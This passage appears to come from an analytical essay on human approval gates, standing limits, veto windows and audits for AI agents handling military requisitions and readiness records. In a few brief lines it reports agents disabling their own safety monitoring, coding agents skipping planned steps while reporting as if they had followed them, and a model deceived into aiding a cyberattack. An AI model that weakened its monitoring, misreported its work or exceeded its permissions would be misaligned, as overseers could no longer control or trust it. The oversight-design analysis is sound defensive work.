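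### Limits on requests per reviewer

It follows from Turan's model that each reviewer should handle a limited number of requests, but nobody can yet say what the limit should be. The model's capacities of 10, 25 and 50 are assumptions. Anthropic's testers did worse after 50 prompts, but a prompt to run a command takes seconds to review, while a fragmentary order takes minutes. To set a limit, a brigade would have to measure what share of errors its own reviewers catch at different points in a shift.

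Ancker's results suggest that the total number of requests may matter less than how many arrive at once and how many repeat something the reviewer already knows. Twenty different requisitions spread over a morning could be easier to review well than eight versions of the same edit in ten minutes. The limit on requests should therefore cover bursts as well as the daily total.

A limit on how many drafts an officer reviews also needs a rule for drafts that arrive after she reaches it. They can wait or go to another qualified officer. If the software approves them automatically, the agent gains a standing authority to act without review, which nobody decided to give it.

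## Responsibility and the freedom to refuse

A well-rested officer may check a requisition properly, find a mistake and still approve it because refusing would cause her more trouble than the mistake is likely to. The first four premises of the argument for a gate then hold, but the fifth, that she is free to refuse, does not.

When people call an officer "responsible" for a requisition, they could mean several things. She has authority to approve it if the rules and the software accept her signature. She has a duty to check it if inspecting the draft is part of her job. She bears the blame if others hold a mistake in it against her afterwards. She has real power to refuse it if she can say no, the refusal holds, and she doesn't suffer for it. An officer can easily have a duty to check the draft and be blamed for its mistakes without having real power to refuse it.

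### A lieutenant and 40 track assemblies

Suppose a lieutenant in the brigade's logistics section reviews the agent's requisition for 40 track assemblies. The commander has authorized her to sign, and her job description requires her to verify every quantity. She works out from the mechanics' notes that the brigade needs only 14.

If she refuses, no track will arrive until someone fixes the agent, because the section no longer has a clerk who writes requisitions. A slide at the evening briefing will list the request as late, with her name beside it. The executive officer, who rates her performance, has said he doesn't want any more late requests. She approves the requisition, and three months later an inspector finds 26 surplus assemblies and her signature on the requisition that ordered them.

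A crude model shows how far her interests can differ from the brigade's. Let *q* be the chance, in her judgment, that a draft is wrong. If she approves a wrong draft, she suffers blame *B*, but only if someone traces the mistake to her, which has probability *d*. Refusing costs her *K* whether the draft is wrong or not. If she considers only her career, she refuses when

*q* × *d* × *B* > *K*

Suppose blame for a mistake would do 100 points of damage to an approver's career, one mistake in ten is traced to her, and refusing a draft does 5 points of damage. She refuses only if she thinks the draft is more likely wrong than right. But if a wrong requisition costs the brigade $8,000 and a refusal costs it $800, the brigade would want her to refuse any draft with more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong. She will therefore approve drafts with a 10 to 50 percent chance of being wrong that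 the brigade would want refused.

Doubling the blame would lower her threshold from 50 to 25 percent, and so would halving what she stands to lose by refusing. But more blame has little effect where mistakes are rarely traced, which is probably true of many record edits.

### Command responsibility

The lieutenant's signature doesn't clear her commander. The U.S. Army's *AR 600-20, Army Command Policy* names authority and responsibility as the key elements of command. A commander may assign parts of both to subordinates and hold them to account for their share, but remains responsible for everything the command does or fails to do. If the lieutenant doesn't check the quantity, she answers for that. If she checks it and can't act on what she finds, the commander answers for running the section that way. (In international criminal law, "command responsibility" has a narrower meaning, and concerns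 commanders who fail to prevent or punish war crimes by their troops.)

An agent may have permission to change a record, but it can't share the responsibility, because nobody can demote, fine or court-martial it. The staff can cut off its access and the vendor can retrain it, which may prevent another mistake but doesn't hold anyone to account for one already made. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, similarly argues that commanders remain just as accountable when machines make decisions faster.

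A sergeant who drafts a requisition can be held responsible for a wrong quantity. When an AI agent drafts it, the sergeant's share of the responsibility falls to other people. Michael Santoro argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute that responsibility should extend to those who design, buy, test and deploy the system. The armed forces already distinguish mistakes from negligence and intentional wrongdoing, and he would apply the same distinctions to an engineer who ignored a known fault. But a brigade commander can discipline a lieutenant much more easily than a vendor's engineer. *Humans Outside the Loop*, a law article, notes that contracts can limit AI developers' liability and proposes shifting liability from the people in the loop to those outside it.

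### Certifying officers

Congress has made certifying officers personally liable for improper government payments. A certifying officer approves a voucher, which is a claim for payment, before a disbursing officer pays it. The U.S. Code's *Responsibilities and relief from liability of certifying officials* makes her responsible for the facts in the voucher and its supporting records, the arithmetic, and the legality of the payment. She must repay any payment that was improper because her certificate was inaccurate, that a law prohibited, or that the government didn't owe. If she certifies a $500,000 invoice for 40 track assemblies and only 14 arrived, she could owe $325,000 for the 26 that didn't.

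The statute allows relief on either of two grounds. The first is that she relied on official records and could not have discovered the truth by reasonable diligence and inquiry. The second is that the government took on the obligation in good faith, no law specifically prohibited the payment, and the government received value for it. She couldn't use the second ground for the 26 assemblies that never arrived. The first would depend on whether the warehouse had recorded 40 assemblies and whether she had reason to doubt that number.

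The law gives the decision on relief from liability to the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office. In 1991 the Justice Department concluded that this was unconstitutional, and the U.S. Treasury now tells certifying officers to petition through their own agency. For officials of the armed forces, the U.S. Code's *General authority to relieve accountable officials and agents from liability* already makes the responsible secretary's finding conclusive.

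According to *Accountable Officials and Certifying Officers*, an older chapter of the Pentagon's financial regulation, the department had no certifying officers until a 1996 law required them, and before then only disbursing officers were liable for erroneous payments. The Department of Defense's *Physical Losses of Funds, Erroneous Payments, and Overages* (2023) defines an accountable official as a member of the armed forces or a civilian employee of the department. An AI agent can prepare a voucher, but under this definition it can't be the official accountable for it.

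Certifying officers also have protections that the lieutenant lacks. They can ask for a ruling on a doubtful voucher before signing, although the 1991 opinion may limit how far a ruling from the Comptroller General would protect them. Under the U.S. Code's *Auditing and Settling Accounts*, an officer who acts in good faith isn't liable for a voucher that went unexamined because of an approved procedure, such as checking only a sample. The lieutenant is answerable for every draft she signs, even if she had no time to read it.

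Good evidence that personal liability improves checking is hard to find. Comparing the number of improper payments before and after 1996 would be a start, but accounting systems and workloads also changed. Liability gives an officer a reason to check more carefully, but also to collect documents that would support a petition for relief, which isn't the same as going to the warehouse to count. Liability covers payments, so it wouldn't apply to the readiness edit.

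### Experiments on accountability

Psychologists have tested accountability more directly than liability. Skitka's NASA report, *Automation*, describes the kind of task they used. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

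The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave wrong instructions on another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.2 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions. They still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events, compared with 84 for students without it.

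In an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 2000, students showed less automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, cites the experiment as evidence that accountability can improve performance, but finds surprisingly little research on the subject.

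What people are accountable for seems to matter. The lieutenant with the track requisition is accountable too, but mainly for lateness, and to a superior who would rather she approved it, so she has no added reason to check the quantity carefully. The students also knew beforehand what they would have to justify, whereas an officer may not learn that a record edit mattered until an investigator calls.

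Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which they could make errors of omission and commission. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance, but those who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and it may just mean that careful pilots both check more and feel more accountable.

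The pilots may have shown no effect because federal rules already make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, so the experiment could add little to the responsibility they already had. A maintenance officer is probably more like the pilots than the students. She already knows that her name is on the edit, so reminding her may not achieve much.

### Moral crumple zones

The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the person nearest to an automated system can protect it in a similar way, by absorbing the blame. Many people control such a system, including its designers and managers, but in Elish's account, the press and the authorities concentrate after an accident on the operator, whose actions are the easiest to see. The operator then gets more blame than their control over the system justifies, and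 the technology keeps its reputation.

In 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, a newspaper headline blamed "human error." Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident but had decided not to shut down the reactor.

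Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Federal investigators later reported that the software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in safety features, including automatic braking, were disabled while Uber's software was controlling the car.

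Elish doesn't deny that operators make mistakes, but the argument relies on a few well-known accidents, which can't show how often blame goes to the wrong person. Elish also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25 radiation machine, which massively overdosed patients in the 1980s. The press blamed the computer, partly because investigators had been at work for months before the story came out. Superiors can also be blamed. The Air Force relieved commanders after the flight from Minot, and in 2008, after Donald's report on the missile parts sent to Taiwan, Defense Secretary Gates had the Air Force's secretary and chief of staff resign.

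Those were nuclear scandals, and they were investigated thoroughly. The military won't appoint an admiral to investigate why a brigade has 26 surplus track assemblies. An inspector will look up who signed, and the inquiry may well end there.

### Green's case against required oversight

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, makes a broader argument, based on 41 laws and policy documents:

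1. People can't reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes.
2. Governments still treat human oversight as a reason to permit algorithms they would otherwise distrust.
3. When such an algorithm does harm, its vendor and the officials who adopted it can blame the person who was overseeing it.

If all three are true, requiring oversight can do more harm than good, because the requirement helps a flawed system get adopted and protects the people who chose it from blame.

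Green supports the first premise with research on automation bias and on judges, who often override risk scores in ways that make decisions worse. But Green also mentions that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. In Michigan, an audit of an unemployment agency's fraud-detection software found that 93 percent of its fully automated accusations were wrong. When a person also reviewed the case, 44 percent were wrong, according to *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023). That rate is still terrible, and the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, but the reviewers probably prevented some false accusations.

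The premise is also weaker for the readiness edit than for most of Green's examples, because an officer can check in the motor pool whether a vehicle has track, whereas a judge has no way to check whether a defendant will commit another crime.

For the second premise, Green cites a 2016 case in which Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing, despite doubts about the score, because the judges remained free to disagree with it. A brigade could reason the same way and answer doubts about whether the agent is accurate enough to edit readiness records by saying that an officer approves every edit. That requirement doesn't show how accurate the agent is, and it shows little about how well the officer reviews the edits.

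The third premise resembles Elish's argument. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, their chief blamed "a horrible investigation" and not the software, which by his own account was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green thinks oversight policies would shift blame in this way even if oversight worked. That seems too strong, because an officer who could easily have caught a mistake but didn't bother to look deserves some of the blame.

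Green would require an agency to justify each algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. A brigade can't put its maintenance software to a public vote, but it could require the same written evidence from anyone who wants to connect an agent to the database, and have someone outside the section judge that evidence.

### What the person is there to do

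Whether oversight works depends on its purpose. Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers put a person in the loop to make up for a machine's weaknesses without saying what that person is supposed to do. They list nine possible roles for that person, which are applied here to the lieutenant.

| Role | What she would do |
|---|---|
| Corrective | Find the wrong quantity |
| Resilience | Take over when the agent fails |
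| Justificatory | Explain to a battalion why it must wait for track |
| Dignitary | Give a soldier a human decision on a personal matter |
| Accountability | Answer for mistakes |
| Stand-in | Show outsiders that the brigade has taken some precaution |
| Friction | Slow the agent down |
| Warm body | Keep her job |
| Interface | Enter units' requests and explain the results |

The person who approves an AI agent's drafts can slow the agent down or reassure outsiders without ever refusing a draft, but she can't correct mistakes unless she is able to refuse. This becomes a problem when a brigade says she is there to correct mistakes but has set up her job so that somebody can be blamed for them.

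Crootof and colleagues think it can be fair to hold the human in the loop responsible if she has the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. These conditions are close to the premises of the argument for an approval gate. The lieutenant had the information, judgment and time to see that 40 was wrong, but not the power to do anything about it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) likewise argues that many failures of human-in-the-loop arrangements are outside the person's control, and warns against making them a scapegoat.

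### What a responsible signer can demand

The best reply to these critics is that signers who are held responsible have a reason to insist on better systems. A certifying officer who might owe $325,000 will want to see a receiving report before she signs. If enough officers refuse to approve edits supported only by an agent's summary, whoever runs the agent will have to supply the mechanics' notes.

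This works only if a refusal causes a problem for someone who can improve the system. When a certifying officer holds up a payment, the supplier will soon complain to people with influence, but when the lieutenant refuses, only the lieutenant gets into trouble. The reply is a good argument for giving someone both responsibility and power, but not for giving them responsibility alone.

Another reply is that without a named signer, blame may disappear rather than move to the vendor or the commander, because so many people each contributed a little. Elish's complaint applies if an investigation stops at the signature, so the investigation should also cover what consequences the signer would have faced for refusing and who put them in place.

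### Making refusal possible

The lieutenant needs to be able to refuse without being penalized for the delay. The evening slide could list "held because of a suspected fault" separately from "late" and leave out her name. Her superiors should judge a refusal by the evidence she had, not by whether the draft turned out to be sound, because a reviewer who is right every time she refuses is probably letting doubtful drafts through. They still need to check a sample of her refusals, since she could otherwise get through her queue by rejecting every draft.

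She also needs a way to reach a superior who can decide before the deadline, preferably someone other than the officer who promised the higher availability figure. If that superior wants the edit to go ahead, he should approve it under his own name, with her objection attached, so that the person with the authority also takes the responsibility. Military law gives her some protection, because signing an official record she knows to be false, with intent to deceive, is an offense, and she has no duty to obey an order to do it. But that protection doesn't cover records she only doubts, which will account for most of her refusals.

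Finally, the staff has to decide in advance what happens when she refuses. The 12 vehicles can stay "not mission capable" until a mechanic has looked at them. If she doubts only three, she should be able to approve the other nine. Someone must still know how to write the track requisition for 14 by hand. The fuel convoy is harder because staying put may be as dangerous as taking the wrong road. Before the agent drafts anything, the convoy commander needs a second route or a safe place to wait.

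The fallback must also stop the agent from resubmitting a refused draft unchanged. Suppose each reviewer independently catches 70 percent of faulty drafts. A faulty draft has a 30 percent chance of getting past one reviewer, but if the agent can try three different reviewers, the chance rises to 66 percent. The system should therefore accept a refused draft again only if it has changed, and should mark the change and return the draft to the officer who refused it.

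## Approving limits in advance instead of single actions

A commander can also set limits before the agent drafts anything. For example, he can let the agent order at most ten track assemblies a month and have the supply system reject anything above that, so he doesn't have to rely on a lieutenant to turn down a requisition for 40. An executive officer who dislikes late requests could pressure the lieutenant through his performance rating, but the supply system would still enforce the limit. The commander decides once, when he has time to think, but he doesn't know what the agent will draft.

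Approving limits in advance gives an agent standing authority to act within them. A staff can also approve a whole plan, stage the agent's changes so they can be discarded, give a person time to veto an action, or audit a sample of actions afterwards.

| Arrangement | When a person judges | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing authority | Before the agent starts | Actions that are too large, too many or of the wrong kind | Wrong actions within the limits |
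| Plan approval | Once per task, before the first step | A wrong goal or method | Departures from the plan, and facts that change on the way |
| Staging | After the agent's work, before it takes effect | Faults that show when the changes are side by side | Effects that the staff can't hold back |
| Veto window | While the action waits, if anyone looks | Faults that someone notices in time | Anything that arrives while nobody is looking |
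| Sampled audit | Days or weeks later | Faults that recur | Most single faults |

### Ceilings on requisitions

Suppose the commander lets the agent requisition ordinary repair parts without a signature, up to $2,000 per order and $10,000 per week. An order for 400 oil filters at $15 each comes to $6,000, so it goes to a person for approval. Any order for track does too, because one assembly costs $12,500. But an order for 100 filters that nobody needs costs $1,500 and goes through without review. The ceilings limit how much the brigade can lose, but they don't make the agent more accurate.

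The cost rule gives a rough idea of where to set the ceiling. With the invented figures for the track requisition, a signature is worth its cost only if an error would lose more than $6,500, so a $2,000 ceiling is cautious. But the loss can exceed the price of the part, because a wrong order for a cheap part can leave a vehicle idle.

Military buying already uses such ceilings for software that follows fixed rules. According to Wisconsin Procurement Institute's *Acquisition Hour* (2019), the Defense Logistics Agency's terms of December 2018 let it award some automatically evaluated purchases worth less than $5,000 before the deadline for quotations. The agency also lets the head of a buying office exclude particular items from automated purchasing, and requires staff to record the reason and report the exclusions monthly. A brigade could keep a similar list of exceptions. It should also keep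 the AI agent from choosing an order's priority, because the Defense Logistics Agency makes commanding officers responsible for assigning priorities accurately.

### Approved plans and staged changes

For the readiness edit, a plan might say that the agent will look up 12 repair jobs and mark a vehicle ready if a mechanic has closed its job. The maintenance officer could object that some repairs also need a road test. She is more likely to find this kind of mistake in a plan than in a list of finished edits, but she can't tell from the plan whether the agent will follow it. Coding agents have skipped planned steps and then written reports that resembled the plan. The system should turn the approved plan into permissions, so the agent can change those 12 entries and nothing else.

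A plan can also save time during an operation. The commander could sign an order that names the fuel convoy's main road, two alternatives and the conditions for switching. The agent could then reroute the trucks in seconds under the order the commander had already approved.

With staging, the person judges the work at the end of the task. *Cordon* (Chen, 2026) describes a system that makes reversible changes in a shadow copy, holds outgoing messages in an outbox, and checks the whole sequence before releasing any of it. If an agent closed 12 repair jobs by mistake and then marked the same vehicles ready, both steps would be in one batch, where the officer or the software could connect them. But like a preview, staging doesn't work for steps that need an answer from outside, such as a depot's confirmation that it has track.

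A change is harder to undo once it has taken effect. According to *Revisable by Design* (2026), software can always roll back what an agent has learned, but whether the agent's changes to the world can be undone depends on the kind of action. The staff can work out the kind in advance. For example, the Defense Logistics Agency's *DLM 4000.25-1* (2017) allows an order to be cancelled only before the vendor ships it. The staff also shouldn't assume that an agent product comes with an undo function. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer included a way to reverse outside effects such as payments.

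### Veto windows

A veto window stops a faulty edit only if someone looks in time and recognizes the fault. If the maintenance officer sees 60 percent of messages before the window closes and recognizes half the faulty edits in them, she stops 30 percent of faulty edits. If every edit had to wait for her approval, she would stop 50 percent, but sound edits would be delayed whenever she was away.

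*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests a window of perhaps 30 seconds for medium-risk actions. An officer who needs four minutes to check a draft could catch only obvious errors in that time.

People tend to want veto windows when they are least able to use them. *Automation management strategies* reports a survey of 206 airline pilots, who strongly preferred automation that waits for their consent. They shifted toward automation that acts by itself when time was short, workload was high or the task was less critical. Low criticality is a good reason to skip approval, but a busy pilot is less likely to notice what needs a veto.

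Even someone who is watching may not know when to step in. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods had air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers work through simulated incidents in a proposed system where aircraft mostly chose their own routes. Controllers found stepping in early hard to justify because it reduced traffic flow and added to their work, but if they waited for better evidence, they had to take over a situation that was already getting worse. Software alarms didn't solve this because their thresholds were usually too early or too late. An officer watching the fuel convoy may likewise have no evidence against the new road when the trucks reach the junction, and by the time a driver reports a broken bridge, the trucks have to turn around.

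### Auditing a sample

If 2 percent of an agent's edits are wrong, an inspector who checks *n* of them at random finds at least one fault with probability

1 − 0.98ⁿ

That comes to 64 percent for a sample of 50 and 95 percent for 150. An audit is therefore a good way to find a recurring fault in an agent. But if the inspector checks 5 percent of the edits, any particular error has a 95 percent chance of being missed, and a commander may have relied on it before the audit.

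The brigade is more likely to catch wrong edits if it checks every edit that moves a readiness figure by more than two percentage points, plus a random sample of the rest. The inspector has to look at the vehicles, not the agent's notes. The results also give the commander evidence for raising or lowering the limits.

### Three proposals for delegating more

Some officers and researchers would go much further, mostly with combat in mind. Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University argue in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026) that a final approval comes too late. By the time a person reviews a proposed strike, an AI system may already have positioned forces and ranked targets, which limits that person's options. Requiring approval for every earlier step would give up the speed that makes AI attractive.

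They would instead translate the commander's intent into constraints and weights that shape all of the system's decisions. *A*(*f*) is the agent's behavior, with lasting elements such as the mission's purpose at low frequencies and quick reactions at high ones. A weighting function *W*(*f*) strengthens or weakens each part to give the governed behavior *S*(*f*). For the fuel convoy, delivery to the units by evening would keep a heavy weight throughout, while the agent's freedom to change roads could shrink as the danger rose. This is a serious answer to Davidovic's objection that the agent has already chosen the facts, because the commander exercises judgment before the agent chooses anything. But Annett and Giordano don't show how to derive *W*(*f*) from an actual order. *A Framework for Adaptive Human-AI Teaming in Military Contexts* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) later applied the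 idea to the Army's standard planning process.

In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli argues for placing the binding control outside the model, so that an enemy can't defeat it by misleading the model. He cites a 2025 cyberattack in which the attackers passed their operation off to a model as an authorized exercise. In his design, a separate mechanism checks each action and holds high-stakes ones for a limited time. If authorization doesn't arrive in that time, the mechanism aborts the action, whereas a veto window would let it proceed. The agent could collect more sensor data by itself, but a strike near civilian infrastructure would need a person's explicit approval. Oktenli's best argument is that such limits make it possible for commanders to use fast systems at all, because they won't confidently deploy a system whose actions they can't limit.

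Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, argues that commanders should treat agents as subordinates. Commanders already know how to delegate to people they can't watch. They test subordinates on real tasks, explain the purpose, set criteria for aborting, and take responsibility for the risk. Testing matters because agents' abilities are uneven. Nichols notes that one model solved a 30-hour robotics task six times out of six, but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

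His argument is strongest for situations where communications fail. A unit that has lost contact with the reviewer can't get each action approved, but an agent that has been given the commander's purpose might still do useful work. He proposes year-long pilots with ten people in each unit, starting with intelligence and cyber operations and excluding lethal force. His evidence comes from agents he runs in his basement to buy computer hardware. He admits that nobody audits him and that his experience there doesn't carry over to combat.

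The proposals conflict most clearly if the convoy loses its radio link. Nichols would want the agent to keep working toward the commander's purpose. Oktenli's mechanism would abort any high-stakes step that nobody had authorized. Annett and Giordano's system would follow the weights that people had set beforehand, so its behavior would depend on whether anyone had thought about a lost link. Nichols also uses guardrails, tool limits and kill switches, so in practice he is closer to Oktenli than his language of command suggests.

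Nichols himself raises a weakness in the comparison with subordinates. Agents that run on the same model can all fail together, whereas one sergeant's mistake doesn't cause a thousand others to make it.

### An experiment with standing rules

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people protect themselves better by setting rules in advance. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or buying a lounge pass. One group decided on every action. A second group decided only on actions that an automated reviewer passed on to them. The third group first chose "allow," "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

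The people who set rules blocked the fewest excessive actions, about 40 percent, compared with 60 percent for those who approved each action and 54 percent for those helped by the automated reviewer. Their prompts fell from 18 to 10.9, but they did not reliably save time once the time they spent on the rules was counted.

The main reason is that they had hardly delegated anything. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved 67 percent of the excessive actions, against 40 percent in the group that saw every action. Yan's data don't explain this difference. Perhaps setting a rule made people feel they had already been careful. Part of the gap may also come from recruitment, because Yan assigned some later participants only to the group with rules.

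Firm rules ("allow" and "never") did better than the overall result suggests, blocking 31 of the 46 excessive actions they covered, or 67 percent. People who choose "never" may be more cautious to begin with, and their rules can also block actions that the task requires. Still, the result suggests that a brigade that writes "ask the maintenance officer" beside every difficult case may have less protection than it expects.

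### Turning intent into rules

Commander's intent is most useful when events depart from the plan, but a rule covers only the events that somebody foresaw. Suppose the staff tells the agent to get fuel forward by evening on roads that can carry the trucks, and refugees then fill the best road. The road still meets the rule, but the commander would never want the trucks to force their way through. The staff could add a rule about refugees, but it wouldn't cover the next event that nobody foresaw.

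Nichols's approach is attractive because a language model might grasp the point without a rule. But *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, another National Defense University article on combining human and AI command, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, concedes that these systems "cannot yet accurately interpret intent." Human subordinates misread intent too, so a fair test would give agents and officers the same unexpected situations and compare their choices with the commander's.

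Ordinary instructions cause a similar problem. "Handle my travel", an example in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), sets no spending ceiling and leaves open whether the agent may buy a nonrefundable ticket. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A brigade's agent could likewise take "keep the readiness figures current" as permission to mark vehicles ready.

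A hard limit applies however the agent interprets the instruction. *Agent Contracts* (2026) contrasts limits stated in a prompt, which a model may ignore, with limits that outside software enforces between the agent's actions. If the agent's account can't write to the status field, the agent can't change that field, whatever it takes "current" to mean. But a hard limit can't correct a misreading that stays within the agent's permissions, such as ordering filters for vehicles that the brigade is about to give away. Software that sorts actions into permitted and forbidden kinds can also err. Yan separately tested a language model that did this sorting and found that a "never" rule would have failed to stop 14 percent of the tools it should have covered.

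### Small actions that add up

If the only limit is $2,000 per order, an agent that places 60 orders a day could spend $120,000 daily without breaking a rule. *SoK* (2026), a review of payments between AI agents, warns that repeated or split transactions can exceed what anyone intended, and that several agents can divide the spending among themselves. The brigade should therefore apply the $10,000 weekly ceiling to the combined spending of all its agents.

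*AIP* (2026), a protocol for passing authority from one agent to another, applies the spending limit to each authorization and requires the software running the agents to track the total. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a ledger that reserves money before each payment and handles competing requests in sequence, so that two orders can't use the same remaining allowance.

Money is also the wrong measure for many combinations of actions, such as closing a repair job and marking a vehicle ready, which both cost nothing. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes six limits for each session, including limits on total reach, irreversible effects and combinations across domains. The agent can't negotiate these limits, and they can only get tighter when it passes work to another agent. The brigade may need only a simpler rule that bars an agent from using a repair job it closed itself as evidence that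 a vehicle is ready.

Approving each action separately doesn't solve the problem of accumulation either. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers with the best screen still approved 22 of 80 requests that were unsafe only because of earlier steps.

### Limits that rise over time

Somebody has to spend a few minutes on every requisition above the ceiling, and most turn out to be fine, so commanders face steady pressure to raise the ceiling. A commander who raises it by 20 percent after each month without a known problem will have multiplied it almost ninefold after twelve such months. A month without known problems is also weak evidence that the requisitions are sound. Even if an inspector checks 100 requisitions and finds no fault, the true fault rate could plausibly be as high as 3 percent.

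Software can cause the same drift without anyone deciding on it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* says a system may learn its thresholds from the user and stop asking about actions she always approves. It would also learn from approvals she gives out of fatigue. In *Provable Authority*, by contrast, a person's approval of a payment above the limit covers only that payment, and the old limit applies to the next one.

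If the agent's authority lapses after 30 days, those who want to keep it have to argue for renewal, preferably with audit results. The authority should also lapse when the model changes, the unit moves, a data source fails or orders arrive much faster than usual. Once it lapses, each of the agent's actions needs individual approval again.

This fallback has two problems. Software can detect only changes that somebody listed, and the return to individual approval is likely to come during a crisis, when drafts arrive in bursts and the officers who used to review them have other jobs. A brigade that delegates routine requisitions should therefore keep enough trained reviewers to take them back, or accept that the agent will stop and units will wait.

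### Which arrangement suits which action

The limits here are illustrations, and a brigade would have to set its own from audits.

| Action | Arrangement | When a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a supplier's street name | Immediate change, sampled audit | If the audit finds a pattern |
| Ordering repair parts for under $2,000 | Standing authority with a weekly total and a 30-day expiry | Above a ceiling, or if the order needs high priority |
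| Ordering 40 track assemblies | Individual approval | Every time |
| Switching the convoy to a road named in the signed order | Plan approval | If none of the named roads is open |
| Sending the convoy down any other road | Individual approval | Every time |
| Marking one vehicle ready after a mechanic closes the job | Standing authority, staged until evening, with some vehicles inspected | If the records conflict |
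| Marking 12 vehicles ready at once | Staging and individual approval | Every time, after a visit to the motor pool |

The single-vehicle edits also need a brigade-wide daily limit, or the agent could mark the same 12 vehicles ready one at a time.

Veto windows suit few of these actions. They make sense when waiting would usually do more harm than a mistake, a mistake is easy to reverse, and someone is definitely watching. A warning order telling drivers to prepare for a move could qualify, since the staff can cancel it by radio before anyone leaves.

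## Testing whether reviewers catch errors

A brigade can test whether reviewers catch errors by placing known faults, called seeded errors, in the drafts they review. For example, a tester could draft an order for 40 track assemblies when the brigade needs only 14, and see whether the lieutenant notices. The brigade can't learn this from her approval rate or by requiring a person to approve every order. It can run a full test on a copy of the system before the agent goes live, and keep seeding a few errors afterwards.

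### What to measure

The tester needs some drafts with deliberately inserted errors and others that someone has checked against the actual vehicles and stores and found correct. This table compares two hypothetical reviewers.

| Measure | Calculation | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Share of faulty drafts she refuses or corrects | 3% | 70% |
| False refusal rate | Share of sound drafts she refuses | 1% | 5% |
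| Approval gap | Approval rate for sound drafts minus the rate for faulty ones | 2 points | 65 points |
| Review time | Median time from opening a draft to deciding | 6 seconds | 4 minutes |

Reviewer A approves 99 percent of sound drafts and 97 percent of faulty ones, which is close to rubber-stamping. If 20 of 1,000 drafts are faulty, she stops fewer than one on average, while reviewer B stops 14 but also refuses 49 sound drafts.

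A refusal should count as a catch only if the reviewer names the actual fault. If she sends back the track order because of a typo in the address, the agent will fix the typo and ask for 40 assemblies again. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that check recommendations, records such "right-reason" catches separately. Review time is weaker evidence because, although six seconds is too short to check an order, a reviewer who takes four minutes may have been on the phone for three of them.

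### Telling faults apart and being willing to refuse

A low catch rate can mean that the reviewer can't recognize faults or that she is reluctant to refuse drafts. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that each draft makes her suspicious to some degree and that she refuses it when her suspicion passes a threshold. Faulty drafts make her more suspicious on average, but some sound drafts look odd and some faulty ones look fine. Her ability to recognize faults is the distance between her average suspicion of faulty drafts and of sound ones, while her willingness to refuse depends on where she sets the threshold.

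The usual measure of ability is

*d*′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false refusal rate)

where *z* converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A *d*′ of zero means that she can't tell faulty drafts from sound ones at all.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False refusal rate | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 3% | 1% | 0.45 |
| Reviewer A after an order to be stricter | 59% | 41% | 0.45 |
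| Reviewer B | 70% | 5% | 2.17 |
| Reviewer B when refusals hurt her career | 18% | 0.1% | 2.17 |

Since the order, reviewer A has caught many more faults, but only because she refuses more drafts, including two in five sound ones. She is no better at recognizing faults, so a commander should not judge her by catch rate alone. She needs better evidence on her screen or more knowledge of vehicles. Reviewer B can already recognize most faults, so when her catch rate drops to 18 percent, the brigade should change how it treats people who refuse drafts. The formula for *d*′ assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve with the same spread for faulty and sound drafts, so *d*′ is only a rough guide.

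The language models in *Beyond Accuracy* rejected too many recommendations, the opposite of reviewer A's problem. They rejected 99 percent of faulty recommendations, but also 58 percent of correct ones. Their *d*′ was about 2.1, nearly as high as reviewer B's. With the same *d*′ and a threshold that wrongly rejected only 5 percent of correct recommendations, they would catch about 68 percent of faulty ones.

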